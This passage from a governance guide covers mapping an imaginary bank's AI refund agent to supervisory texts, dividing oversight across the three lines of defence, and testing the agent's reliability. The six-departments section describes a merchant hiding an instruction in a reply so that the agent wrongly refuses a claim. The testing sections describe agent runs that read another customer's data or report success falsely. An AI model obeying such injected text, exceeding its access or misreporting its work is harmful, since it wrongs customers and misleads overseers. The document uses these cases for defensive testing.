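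Recording these details from the start avoids having to reread the texts to recover them later. Anyone who needs only a plain list of pairs can delete the extra column.

### Why links do not chain

Banks can be tempted to save work by joining maps together. If a bank has linked its controls to a catalogue, and the publisher has linked the catalogue to a law, the bank may conclude that its controls meet the law. Consider three invented items:

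- **A, the bank's objective:** a person approves refunds above $200, and the bank logs the approval.
- **B, an item in a catalogue:** a person approves large payments, and a customer can ask a person to reconsider a refusal.
- **C, a law:** a customer can ask a person to reconsider a refusal, and the bank replies within 15 days.

A and B both include approving large payments, and B and C both include reconsidering refusals, but A and C have nothing in common. The joined map would show a link between the bank's control and the law, even though a customer whose $90 claim the agent refused would have nobody to appeal to.

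Percentages make the mistake look more precise. Suppose A, B and C each contain ten statements, A shares five with B, and B shares five with C. A could meet all of C, if the two are identical, or none of it, if they share different halves of B and have nothing else in common. Multiplying 50% by 50% suggests that A meets a quarter of C in both cases.

A chain of mappings holds when A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, because A is then a subset of C. But when A and C are both subsets of B, they may be unrelated. This happens often because catalogues have broad headings. A payment limit and a password rule could both come under "controls", but a bank with only the password rule would still have no payment limit.

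A logically valid chain of mappings can still fail in practice if one mapper compared wording and the other compared functions. Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way as B supports C, because each mapping has its own purpose and assumptions. Other people's mappings can still help a bank find relevant passages, and NIST runs a programme where experts submit mappings that anyone can look up and compare. But the bank should read both texts itself before it relies on one of those links.

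### Four rows for the refund agent

The bank starts with four controls. The first table contains the bank's own side of the map.

| | Refund limit | Human review of large refunds | Change of model version | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | The agent pays more than it may | A large refund rests on the agent's mistake | An update changes how the agent behaves | A fault continues while staff look for the cause |
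| **Control objective** | Refunds without staff approval add up to no more than $200 per dispute | Before a refund above $200 leaves, a person who has read the letter and the transactions approves it | The agent handles no live dispute on a version the bank has not tested and approved | A manager can stop all the agent's payments within five minutes, at any hour |
| **Control** | The payment system adds up refunds and rejects any excess | The checkpoint sends the full file to a reviewer | Software blocks any version that is not on the approved list | A switch revokes the agent's access to the payment function |
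| **Owner** | Head of payment systems | Head of card disputes | Manager of the AI platform | Head of card disputes |
| **Test** | Try two refunds of $180 on one dispute | Add cases with known errors to the queue | Compare the versions in the log with the approved list | Hold an unannounced drill |
| **Evidence** | Record of the rejection; list of all payments | Reviewers' decisions and the files they opened | Log entries, test results and approvals | Times of the order and of the last payment |
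| **Frequency** | Quarterly | Monthly | At every change, and monthly | Twice a year, once at a weekend |

The second table links the four objectives to supervisory texts by function, and each relationship runs from the bank's objective to the expectation. The OCC entries use the OCC's descriptions of its pillars and components. The MAS entries use control areas from the announcement, as republished by Mondo Visione, of the November 2025 draft, so the bank would need to check them against the final Guidelines. The UK entries are based on the assumptions that SS1/23 applies to the bank and that the agent's language model counts as a model.

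| Objective | OCC framework | MAS Guidelines | PRA SS1/23 (UK) | DORA (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund limit | Subset: prevent unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Subset: robust controls in proportion to the risk | Subset: restrictions on a model's use | None |
| Human review | Subset: human review, in and on the loop | Subset: human oversight | Subset: mitigants for a model's weaknesses | None |
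| Model version | Intersects: new assessment after a material change | Subset: change management | Intersects: independent validation | Subset: controlled changes to systems |
| Suspension | Subset: detect, contain and recover from failures | Subset: human oversight | Subset: restrictions on a model's use | Subset: contain incidents and limit damage |

**Refund limit.** The limit prevents only one kind of unauthorised action. It would not stop the agent from reading a neighbour's transactions, so the OCC entry is a subset. The DORA entry reflects the difference between limiting access and limiting refund amounts. DORA requires firms to limit access to their systems to what approved tasks need, but an agent with access only to the payment tool could still pay $900.

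The limit also fits SAFR, but the bank should record that link in a separate column. Otherwise a reader might think MAS requires SAFR.

**Human review.** Staff who approve large refunds are in the loop, but the OCC's component also includes people on the loop, so the bank needs another row for them. The AI Act's duty of human oversight applies to high-risk uses, and card refunds are probably not one, so the bank should leave the duty out of the EU column and record the reason in the map. The duty would apply if the bank let the agent decide who gets a credit card.

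**Change of model version.** The bank tests every new version, even one with trivial changes, whereas the OCC suggests a new assessment only after material changes. But those include changes to tools, data and purpose, which the bank's objective leaves out, so the OCC entry is an intersection. The SS1/23 entry is also an intersection, because the objective does not specify who tests the new version. The bank could bring its objective closer to SS1/23 by requiring the testers to be independent of the people who run the agent.

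*Control 2.6* has a similar rule for version changes. A firm should treat even a change in the supplier's default model as a model change, with an impact assessment and a new validation suited to the agent's risk tier.

If the agent began to refund $200 on every dispute, the bank would lose about $460 in five minutes. The suspension switch contains the failure but does not settle the roughly 670 disputes that arrive each day. The OCC's resilience pillar also includes continuing critical business processes, so the bank needs another row for the staff who take over.

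### A shared control and an empty row

The suspension control helps meet expectations in all four texts. Each drill produces a single record of when the order was given, when the last payment was made and which manager gave the order. If the teams for the four jurisdictions each held two drills a year, the bank would interrupt its refunds eight times instead of twice and learn little more.

None of the four controls meets MAS's expectation on fairness, one of the control areas in the draft. Suppose customers with poor English file 2,000 of the 20,000 disputes, and the agent wrongly refuses 30 valid claims a month, 20 of them from those customers. The agent then wrongly refuses 1% of their disputes, compared with about 0.06% of everyone else's, so they are 18 times as likely to lose money they are owed.

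All four controls could work perfectly while this went on. No refund would exceed the limit or reach a reviewer, the model version would stay the same, and nobody would have a reason to suspend the agent. The bank needs a fifth control, such as a monthly re-examination of refused claims that compares error rates between groups of customers. It would also help with the UK's Consumer Duty.

Some controls also match no supervisory expectation. The bank compares each refund with the original charge, which would catch the currency error that costs $2 per refund and $30,000 a month. None of the four texts specifically mentions such a check. Supervisors write for thousands of firms and cannot list every fault that a particular agent might have, so the omission alone does not justify removing the check to save money. A control with no matching expectation does need a business reason, such as preventing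 this loss.

### What ready-made catalogues offer

A bank can start from four existing catalogues instead of writing every control objective from scratch. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and applies to organisations of any kind. The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework adapts it for US financial firms. The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, developed this adaptation, and the US Treasury announced it. The MindForge handbook comes from Singapore's industry consortium. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and a firm can pay an outside body to certify that it complies.

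| Catalogue | Date | Size | Use for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | 72 subcategories | General outcomes, including a way to deactivate a system |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | 38 controls in its main annex | A management system for AI of any kind |
| Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework | February 2026 | 230 control objectives | Detailed objectives for financial firms, selected by how far a firm has adopted AI |
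| MindForge handbook | March 2026 for the detailed version | 17 considerations | Includes guardrails, changes and contingency plans; agents are in scope |

The longest catalogue is not necessarily the best for agents. Working from MindForge's 17 considerations, the bank would write at least three of its four rows, since a payment limit is a guardrail, a new model version is a change and a suspension is part of a contingency plan. But the handbook leaves some questions about agents open. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* reports that MAS would form a workgroup to develop frameworks for emerging technologies, including agentic AI.

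MindForge's detailed handbook also follows the structure of MAS's draft Guidelines, so part of the mapping is already done for a bank in Singapore. An ISO certificate can reassure customers and business partners that a firm has a system for managing AI, but it is not evidence that the refund limit worked in March.

Singapore's banking association published another handbook in March 2026, on guardrails for generative AI. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, it draws on more than 30 uses of AI at member banks and comes with a spreadsheet of specific controls. Its two case studies cover document extraction and summarisation, and code writing. The bank could use the first case study for the part of the agent that reads letters, but would need another source for the part that makes payments.

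The catalogue that contains *Control 2.6* is more specific about agents than any of these. Its entries list responsibilities for all three lines of defence, the evidence to keep and the related controls. But much of the advice is about settings and reports in Microsoft's products, so a bank with a different supplier would have to rewrite that advice.

### How maps go wrong

The April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes agents, so the correct entry for the refund agent is "none", perhaps with a note that the bank has chosen to follow some of the guidance anyway. A mapper may link the agent to the guidance by mistake because the agent contains a model. The older fraud model, which the guidance does cover, needs its own entry.

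In the refund agent's map, 14 of the 16 cells for links are filled, but none of those links is "equal" or "superset", so no single control fully meets any of the expectations. A manager who counted filled cells could still report 88% coverage to the board. Several controls can meet an expectation together, but the mapper has to check what each contributes, because two controls that each meet half of it may meet the same half.

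A filled cell also doesn't show whether the control works. If a software update disabled the payment limit for three days in March, the bank's map would still have 14 links in April. The map needs a separate column for the date and result of the latest test.

A bank may map its controls to the OCC's framework to prepare for an examination, but recording a control as "required by the OCC" would be false, because the framework is an examiner aid and does not have the force of law. The error can also do damage. If the bank turns the suggestion that it "may" test a suspension into a policy of monthly tests and then misses a month, its auditors will report a breach of a rule that no supervisor made, and staff may spend time on the missed test that they should have spent on the fairness gap.

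The opposite mistake is worse. If the map lists DORA beside the OCC's framework without recording that only DORA is binding, a team short of time may postpone the work that DORA requires. A column for legal force prevents both mistakes.

The OCC's April bulletin rescinded the 2011 guidance on model risk, so every map that cited that guidance needed new links. *Control 2.6* wrongly describes a 2017 FDIC letter as adopting OCC Bulletin 2026-13, which the OCC issued nine years later. Somebody apparently replaced the old bulletin's number with the new one throughout. The page does quote the exclusion of agents and warn that its section references follow the old guidance.

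Another page on the same website, *SR 26-2 / OCC Bulletin 2026-13*, describes the principles of the 2011 guidance as "the applicable standard" for generative AI until new guidance arrives, although the agencies had withdrawn them. It also lists stronger requirements for boards among the changes, but the new guidance assigns boards no specific tasks, so a bank that copied this entry would prepare its directors for the wrong duties.

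The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and intends to update it regularly. Each link should therefore include the date of the text it refers to, and the bank should recheck the link whenever the text or the control changes.

NIST's relationship types can reduce that work. The bank first maps the old version of a text to the new one. If 170 of the 200 old statements are equal in meaning to new ones, the bank has to reconsider only the links to the other 30 and review any entirely new statements. Replacing the document's title throughout is faster, but it treats all 200 statements as if their meaning had not changed.

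### One map for several countries

With one map, a bank with branches in New York, London, Frankfurt and Singapore writes each objective once and links it to every country's texts. When the supplier changes its model, the bank can use one set of test results to answer questions from all four supervisors. If it kept a separate map for each country, four teams would describe the same payment limit in different words and test it separately.

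MAS's draft partly accommodates this approach. It would let branches and subsidiaries of foreign groups use their parent's framework for managing AI risks, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*. The Singapore branch would then not need to create its own risk tiers, but it would still have to check that the parent's framework meets MAS's expectations.

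A common map works less well where countries define the scope of supervision differently. For example, the rule-based invoice program may interest an American examiner but fall outside MAS's draft definition of AI. The map should therefore record which supervisors' texts apply to each program.

Accountability also remains national. The map may list the head of card disputes in New York as the owner of human review, but British supervisors will want to know which senior manager is accountable for the London business. The bank can add a local owner to the row.

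Some groups try to avoid such differences by following the strictest rule everywhere. But a control built for the EU's AI Act may not satisfy Singapore, even though Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* describes MAS's draft Guidelines as generally less prescriptive than the Act. The Act's high-risk duties probably do not apply to the refund agent, while the Guidelines apply to all forms of AI. For this agent, a group that copied only its AI Act obligations would miss most of what MAS expects.

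There may be no strictest rule to follow, because two countries' requirements can conflict. Suppose one country requires a bank to keep the agent's logs for seven years, and another requires it to delete customers' data after five. Scarfone and colleagues call such a relationship "contrary". No single retention period satisfies both, so the bank has to store the two countries' logs separately.

An agent's error rate can also be low across the group but high in one country. If the agent wrongly pays 200 of 20,000 disputes, the group's error rate is 1%. But if 40 of those errors are among 1,000 disputes in Singapore, the rate there is 4%, perhaps because the agent misreads local merchants' names. The bank can use the same control and test design in all its branches, but it needs a separate sample from Singapore to detect the higher rate there.

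## Who does what in the three lines

A control map lists one owner for each control, but someone also has to set the refund agent's limit, question it, test it and decide when to change it. Banks divide this work among the three lines of defence. The work is harder to divide for an agent because half a dozen departments in the second line alone may each claim responsibility for it.

### Where the model came from

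The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) set out the three lines model in a position paper in January 2013. Arndorfer and Minto (2015) describe this model as the most common benchmark for assigning control work in *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*.

The idea is older than the paper. According to *The three lines of defence: a health warning*, a commentary on Risk.net, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets global standards for bank regulation, had already used it in its 2011 principles for operational risk. IIA Netherlands' *Important update Three Lines Model* reports that Jenitha John, who led the IIA's later revision of the model, said organisations had used it for more than two decades.

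The 2020 revision dropped "of Defense" from the name because, as the IIA (2020) explained, decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defence. The revision also treats a line as a role instead of a department, so one team, or even one person, may have both first-line and second-line roles.

The Basel Committee gives banks less freedom. Under its *Operational risk* (2026), a unit with both first-line and second-line functions should document which are which and emphasise the independence of the second-line functions. In larger banks, the operational risk function should not report to the units that take the risks. *Operational risk* is part of the committee's *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026), a draft compilation of older guidelines. The committee's decisions have no legal force, but national authorities incorporate its guidelines into their own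 rules in various ways.

Banks have struggled to apply the model. In 2014 the committee reviewed how they had implemented its principles and found that banks needed more guidance on who does what in the three lines, according to its 2021 revision on Better Regulation.

### Dividing the work on the refund agent

At the imaginary bank, the head of card disputes owns the agent. The department proposes the agent's limits, reads the daily totals, investigates alarms and reports losses, including those its controls failed to prevent. It should also report when it lacks the staff or tools for this work, a duty the Basel Committee assigns to the first line.

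The engineers who maintain the payment limit are also in the first line. The IIA puts support functions there, although some firms place them in the second line because they don't deal with customers. If the bank made that mistake, it might treat the engineers' word as an independent test of whether their own limit works.

The second line writes the standards that every agent must meet, such as a tested way to suspend it. It forms its own view of the agent's risk rating, tests the main controls independently and can stop a launch. The Basel Committee expects it to provide evidence that it has challenged the first line. For example, a record could show that the card department asked for a $300 limit, a risk officer objected because staff recover only 30% of wrong refunds, and the bank settled on $200.

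To check the work of the other two lines, internal auditors could pick three changes to the agent and find out whether the risk officers opened the test results before approving each change. The auditors would also check whether the risk officers were independent of the card department.

The bank can avoid many arguments by settling in advance who makes each decision:

| Decision | Proposes | Challenges | Decides |
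|---|---|---|---|
| Launch the agent | Head of card disputes | Operational risk, with other specialists | Head of retail banking; the chief risk officer can block it |
| Set the risk tier | Head of card disputes | Operational risk | Head of operational risk |
| Raise the limit to $300 | Head of card disputes | Operational risk and compliance | Head of retail banking; the chief risk officer can block it |
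| Use a new model version | Manager of the AI platform | Validators | Head of card disputes, once the validators approve |
| Suspend payments | Anyone who sees a fault | Nobody until afterwards | Any duty manager in card disputes or operational risk |
| Restart payments | Head of card disputes | Operational risk | Head of retail banking, once operational risk agrees |
| Leave a known weakness in place | Head of card disputes | Operational risk | Head of retail banking up to $10,000 a month; the board's risk committee above that |
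| Audit the agent | Head of internal audit | Managers may comment | The board's audit committee |

The head of operational risk sets the tier because a lower tier means fewer tests, which would benefit the card department. Most of the other decisions stay with the business, which bears the consequences. The chief risk officer's veto would have little effect if the chief executive could quietly overrule it, so the bank should require a written reason for any override and send it to the board.

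One person can stop the agent, but restarting it requires two departments. An unnecessary stop from Friday evening to Monday morning would delay about 1,670 disputes. Over the same weekend, the faulty update in the earlier example would have led to about $333,000 in payouts, so the duty manager should not have to find a second person before stopping the agent.

If the risk officers can veto an agent, the card department may blame them when one they approved goes wrong. IBM Promontory's *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions*, a consultancy's white paper from February 2026, suggests a formal confirmation that keeps the first line accountable for an agent's intended use, limitations and remaining risks. At the imaginary bank, the head of card disputes would sign this confirmation before launch, and the risk officers' approval would mean only that they had found no reason to stop the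 agent.

### Six departments and one agent

In a large bank, the second line is several teams. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026) places risk management and compliance there, and banks often add specialists in cyber security, privacy and suppliers.

Suppose the card department wants the refund agent to email merchants and ask for proof of delivery. Each department would examine a different part of the change:

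| Department | Its question |
|---|---|
| Model risk | Does the agent interpret merchants' replies correctly? |
| Operational risk | What happens to disputes if merchants don't reply? |
| Compliance | Will customers still get an answer within the legal deadline? |
| Cyber security | Could a reply make the agent pay money or reveal data? |
| Privacy | How much does the email tell the merchant about the customer? |
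| Supplier risk | May the model's supplier store the replies? |

All six could be satisfied and still miss an obvious fraud, in which a dishonest merchant hides an instruction in its reply that makes the agent refuse the customer's claim. Cyber security looked for payments and leaks, not refusals. Compliance checked only whether the agent met the deadline, which it did. Model risk tested the agent only on honest replies.

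Separate reviews are also slow. If each department takes two weeks and starts when the previous one finishes, the bank needs twelve weeks to approve the change. That is too long if a supplier gives thirty days' notice before withdrawing an old model version.

Departments can also use different terms for the same event. If a merchant's hidden instruction caused 40 wrong refusals, the cyber security team might record an attack, the model risk team an error and the compliance team a set of complaints. The Basel Committee warns that inconsistent terms make a bank more likely to fail to assign responsibility for a risk.

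**One lead function** coordinates the review, collects the other departments' findings and looks for problems that the separate reviews miss. The Basel Committee describes a similar arrangement for operational risk, in which the central risk function typically draws on compliance, legal, finance and IT. With one lead, the six reviews can run at the same time, and the card department has one person to call. The main danger is that the lead will underrate problems outside its own field. An operational risk officer might treat a breach of privacy law as a minor issue, so the privacy department needs the right to block a change on legal grounds.

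**A joint committee** lets all six departments hear the same facts and decide together, which makes it easier to spot a fraud that concerns several of them. But if every member has a veto and a 10% chance of objecting to a sound change, and they judge independently, the committee will block 47% of sound changes. If the majority decides instead, five members can outvote the only one who understands the problem. Committees also make it hard to hold anyone responsible. *Changing banking for good* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' report on British banking after the financial crisis, criticised executives who argued that everyone had been party to a decision and so no individual was to blame. It called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence".

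**A dedicated AI risk team**, whose specialists test agents every day, would probably think of the hidden instruction first. Five specialists at $200,000 each would cost $1 million a year. That is $10,000 per agent at a bank with a hundred agents, but hard to justify at a bank with three. The team would also know less about refund law than compliance does.

For the refund agent, a lead function is the best choice. Operational risk should be the lead because most of the agent's failures would be wrong payments and interrupted service. The operational risk team can borrow a few AI testers from a central pool and refer only the disputes it cannot resolve to a committee. An agent that decides who gets a loan might need compliance or model risk as its lead instead.

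Future EU rules may affect this choice. Draft technical standards would clarify the roles of the board, senior management and the independent operational risk function, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on RTS on operational risk management framework* (2026).

### Is an agent a model?

If a bank's validators test only models, they will not test an agent unless it counts as a model. The April 2026 guidance does not settle whether agents are models. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies exclude agents from the guidance in a footnote, but in that footnote they still call them "agentic AI models."

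Two months before the exclusion, IBM Promontory argued for treating agents as models. It said agents need no new form of governance, only model risk management applied more continuously and combined with operational risk management. The two complement each other because the methods used for models can also analyse an agent's errors, while the resulting losses are mostly operational.

Some specialists want validation despite the exclusion. The Risk.net article *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* describes a paper by Sharma, who recommends formal validation of generative AI before use. Sharma concedes that large general-purpose models are difficult to validate in the traditional sense, but wants the process to expose their false statements and opacity. The recommendation draws on tests whose results Sharma kept confidential, so other banks cannot judge how much validation helped.

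The argument against is that an agent contains much more than a model. The refund agent's payment limit is a fixed rule, which the US definition of a model would exclude even if the guidance covered agents. Agents that work together add another problem. The earlier American Banker commentary on the guidance notes that SR 11-7 gave each model a named owner and an independent validator, whereas one agent's output can become the next agent's input. If one agent misreads a letter and another pays the wrong refund, two validators could each find that the agent they reviewed did what its input called for.

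The bank does not need to settle the definition if it assigns each part of the agent to someone. Model validators can test whether the language model interprets dispute letters correctly. Technology risk staff can test the payment limit and the suspension switch. Operational risk, as the lead, can arrange tests of the whole agent from the letter to the payment. The Federal Reserve's guidance supports this flexibility for the models it covers, stating that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how a bank organises its risk function.

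The worst outcome would be for the validators to drop the agent from their list because of the exclusion while every other department assumed they were still testing it. The card department would then be the only one checking its own agent.

If a bank also operates in Britain, the same tests may have to meet the PRA's principle of independent validation. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes international approaches as increasingly divergent, which is a good reason to have one team of validators whose work satisfies the stricter requirement.

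Validators may not always have time to finish, for example if a supplier withdraws the refund agent's model at two weeks' notice. The US guidance also allows a bank with an urgent need to use a model before validation is complete, with limits or closer monitoring. The bank could apply this to the replacement model by lowering the refund limit to $50 until the validators finish.

### Blurred responsibility and false security

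The Parliamentary Commission concluded that the three lines appeared to have promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge the front line. In much of the system, people followed the process without using judgement.

This is serious criticism from people who had questioned many bankers, but it does not show that another arrangement would have worked better. Many banks used the three lines, and the Commission had no comparable group of banks without them. The Commission also left the lines in place when it proposed remedies, which were to assign each key responsibility to a named senior person and to give the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit direct access to the board. Parliament later enacted the senior managers regime, as the chair of the Treasury Committee noted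 at a hearing.

Roles are still unclear at many banks. American Banker's *Easing capital rules will require banks to rediscover self-discipline* cites a survey by the consultancy Accenture in which only 24% of North American banks reported clearly defined roles between the first and second lines. Accenture sells advice to banks and may benefit from such a finding, but a bank can easily check its own position by asking the card department and operational risk separately who may restart the refund agent, then comparing the answers.

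False security is harder to detect. Suppose each line has a 20% chance of missing a fault in the agent. If all three look for it independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.8%. If the second and third lines instead rely on the card department's monthly report, the organisation chart still shows three lines, but those two will miss whatever the report leaves out. The chance that all three miss the fault is then 20%.

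Arndorfer and Minto describe how Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, held unauthorised positions for more than a year. The back office and risk control noticed irregularities and made several inquiries, but Kerviel gave false answers that nobody challenged forcefully enough. Risk officers who ask why refunds have tripled could make the same mistake if they accept "it's the holiday season" without looking at the refunds.

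The third line can also find a real problem but report it too late. At the Swiss bank UBS, internal auditors found weak controls at the desk trading US mortgage derivatives, but took months to finish their report. A report on the refund agent that took as long might describe a model version no longer in use.

Bonuses are part of the problem. Arndorfer and Minto observe that first-line managers have usually earned theirs by meeting financial targets. If the head of card disputes gets a bonus for a low cost per dispute, a higher refund limit helps them earn it by reducing staff reviews and speeding up the queue. Arndorfer and Minto suggest paying no bonus until the manager has met a mandatory control objective. FMSB's *3 Lines Model* (2023), a review by a financial industry body, similarly warns that a poor culture undermines well-designed frameworks and policies.

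### Skills and independence

Arndorfer and Minto found that second-line staff may lack the expertise to challenge complex models, partly because first-line jobs pay better. The gap may be wider with agents. The people who best understand the refund agent work on the bank's AI platform or for the supplier, and a risk officer who has never built an agent may not know what to ask them.

The bank can pay its testers more, move engineers into the second line or hire outside testers. IBM Promontory also expects risk staff to use agents in their own work, for example to detect early warning signs, and acknowledges that these staff would then rely on the kind of system they have to challenge. The danger is greatest if they check the refund agent with a model from the same supplier. If that model shares half the agent's misreadings, it will miss at least 100 of the 200 wrong refunds a month, no matter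 how many disputes it reviews.

The second line often has to work closely with the first line to acquire those skills, and it can lose its independence as a result. Arndorfer and Minto warn that control staff who work closely with risk-takers may come to share their views. A risk officer who helped design the refund agent's evidence check might be slow to recognise that it misses forged receipts.

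But keeping risk officers away until the final test would be wasteful. An officer who sees an early plan can point out that the limit applies to each payment and not to the whole dispute, and the engineers can fix it in an afternoon. The officer should state the result the bank needs and let the engineers decide how to achieve it. A different officer should then test the controls. If a bank has only two risk officers, each can test the controls the other advised on.

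The IIA considers second-line roles part of management and "never fully independent", whatever the reporting lines. Internal auditors have to be more independent, and should decline to give assurance on anything they were recently responsible for. An auditor who helped write the agent's permitted-use statement this spring should not audit it in the autumn.

*The three lines of defence: a Sisyphean labour?*, another Risk.net article, reports that many banks, including HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander, have revised their frameworks by adding intermediate lines or by assigning staff to lines by activity instead of department. Banks told Risk.net that placing risk controllers in the first line had been costly and had left it top-heavy. A controller in the card department would notice problems sooner than a risk officer outside it, but the bank would still need someone else to test the controller's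 work.

### A fourth line

Arndorfer and Minto proposed strengthening the three-lines model by adding external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line. They would remain outside the bank but have a defined role in its system of controls, and would exchange information with internal audit under rules on what each may share. The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, published the paper, but the views are the authors' own.

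For agents, the strongest argument for the proposal is that outsiders can compare banks. A supervisor who can read the internal audit findings of the ten banks in the earlier example might trace their losses to the shared supplier.

A fourth line would do less about faults at a single bank. External auditors concentrate on the accounts, where the refund agent's residual loss of $84,000 a year would be too small to matter. Examiners see only part of a bank's work, and usually after the event. Arndorfer and Minto themselves warn that more disclosure could change people's behaviour for the worse. For example, the card department might record fewer doubts about the agent if it knew a supervisor would read them.

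The proposal also puts the supervisor in the awkward position of helping to run the bank's system of controls and later judging whether it worked, much like a risk officer who tests a control they designed.

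## How the second line tests an agent

At the imaginary bank, operational risk leads the review of the refund agent, with help from a few AI testers. The reviewers need evidence that the agent usually decides disputes correctly and that the controls around it work when it doesn't. The OCC's framework for examiners (2026) suggests that higher-consequence uses may warrant more independent validation. According to Morrison Foerster, the range, rigour and frequency of testing may also depend on how material the use is. The bank has to work out its own sample sizes and pass marks from this.

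### Reviewing the purpose and design

Testers can find some faults before they run the agent. For example, the refund agent is allowed to read only the disputing customer's records. If its lookup tool accepts any customer's name, nothing enforces that limit, and a tester can find this in an hour by reading the tool's specification.

*Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2026) counts a control as binding only if software can apply it as a fixed rule without relying on the language model. This is a useful way to sort controls at this stage. The $200 limit is binding under this definition, but an instruction to be careful with customers who file many disputes is not.

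In the same framework, the first line builds and runs the tests and proposes the pass marks, while the second line reviews the methods, challenges the pass marks and approves the remaining risk. This means less work for the second line, but the people who want to launch the agent then choose most of the test cases. Operational risk should therefore rerun some of the card department's tests and add cases that the agent's builders have never seen.

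The testers also need to check what the bank has built around the supplier's model. The April 2026 guidance excludes agents, but its approach to bought models is a useful guide. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, either the bank or an outside party validates a bought model, and the bank documents any customisation. The refund agent's instructions and tools are customisations, so good results for the supplier's model alone would show little about how the agent pays refunds.

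Szpruch and colleagues would reduce the work further by testing capabilities that several agents share. If the bank had already tested how its complaints agent reads customers' letters, testers would reuse that evidence for the refund agent and concentrate on what is new, such as its power to make payments.

However, results from one business may not hold in another. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran AI models on 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69% of its attempts in retail but only 8% in car insurance. The bank should test the agent on at least a small set of card disputes before relying on results from complaints.

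### Testing before launch

The testers need a copy of the bank's systems with invented customers, so that a wrong refund costs nothing. Li and colleagues reset their simulated databases before every attempt. Without a reset, a refund from the first run could still be on file in the second, and the agent might rightly refuse to pay again.

Most test cases can be disputes that staff have already settled, but few of these will involve attacks or technical faults, so the testers should add letters with hidden instructions, claims just above and below $200, and lookups that return nothing. Failed lookups deserve particular attention because about 80% of the failures that Li and colleagues classified involved agents that did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful search. Some agents carried on as if the action had worked.

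The same dispute should also appear in several wordings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, one of them in customer service. Most models coped well with deliberate tool failures and changes to the data format, but many did worse when only the wording of the instructions changed.

An answer key can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service test because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. With a faulty key, testers could reject a good agent or approve one that makes the same mistake as the key. At the bank, two experienced people should independently settle each dispute used in the test, and a tester should reread every case the agent appears to fail and some that it passes.

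### Checking the whole sequence of actions

An agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. Suppose a customer is owed $140, and the refund agent handles the dispute in four separate test runs:

| Run | What the agent did | Refund | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up the charge, then paid | $140 | None |
| 2 | Looked up a neighbour's transactions, then the customer's, then paid | $140 | It read private data |
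| 3 | Paid, then looked up the charge | $140 | It paid without evidence |
| 4 | Tried to pay $900, was blocked, then paid the right amount | $140 | Only the limit prevented a large loss |

A tester who checked only the refund would pass all four. The agent's message to the customer is even weaker evidence. In about 10% of the failures Li and colleagues examined, the agent changed a record but left it in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting success.

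Li and colleagues therefore check the database after each run for wrong, missing or extra changes. This check would still pass the second run, because reading a neighbour's transactions changes nothing in the database. The tester needs the list of tool calls to catch it.

Szpruch and colleagues write rules for the sequence itself, such as a ban on any payment before approval. For the refund agent, the rules could require a lookup before every payment and limit lookups to the disputing customer. But testers should not require one exact sequence, because an agent that reads the letter before the transactions and one that reads them in the opposite order may both be right.

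### Whether the agent succeeds every time

If the agent succeeds on a dispute 95% of the time and its runs are independent, the probability that it succeeds eight times in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that runs are often not independent. An agent could also average 95% by always settling the same 95% of disputes correctly and always failing on the rest. It would then succeed eight times in a row on 95% of disputes.

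The difference matters to the bank even though each customer files a dispute only once. If the agent always fails on cancelled hotel bookings, the bank can send those disputes to staff. If its errors could fall on any dispute, the bank can't tell which ones to send and must rely on later checks.

Testers can use a limited number of runs to estimate how likely an agent is to succeed repeatedly. Suppose the agent settles a dispute correctly in eight of ten runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) calculates what share of all groups of eight runs contain only successes. Only one of the 45 groups does, so the estimate is 2.2%. With nine successes it would be 20%, and with ten it would be 100%. Because a single run changes the estimate so much, testers should average the estimates from many disputes.

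In June 2024, Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, developed τ-bench, which tests whether an agent can complete the same task repeatedly. Agents based on GPT-4 completed fewer than half of the tasks in one attempt and about 25% eight times in a row. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), one of the harder tests written since, gave agents 97 banking tasks, such as replacing cards and disputing transactions, with the rules spread over about 700 documents.

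| Test | Model | Success in one run | Success in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, business tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 runs) |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% (20 runs) |
| | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 runs) |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% (20 runs) |
| Shi and colleagues, banking tasks | Best result for any model | 25.5% | 13.4% (4 runs) |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 look almost equal after one run, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt at far more tasks. Its failures were concentrated on particular tasks, while Kimi-K3 often succeeded on one attempt at a task and failed on the next. If Claude Opus 5 had had a 66.5% chance of success on each attempt at every task, independent of its other attempts, it would have completed only about 0.03% of tasks 20 times in a row.

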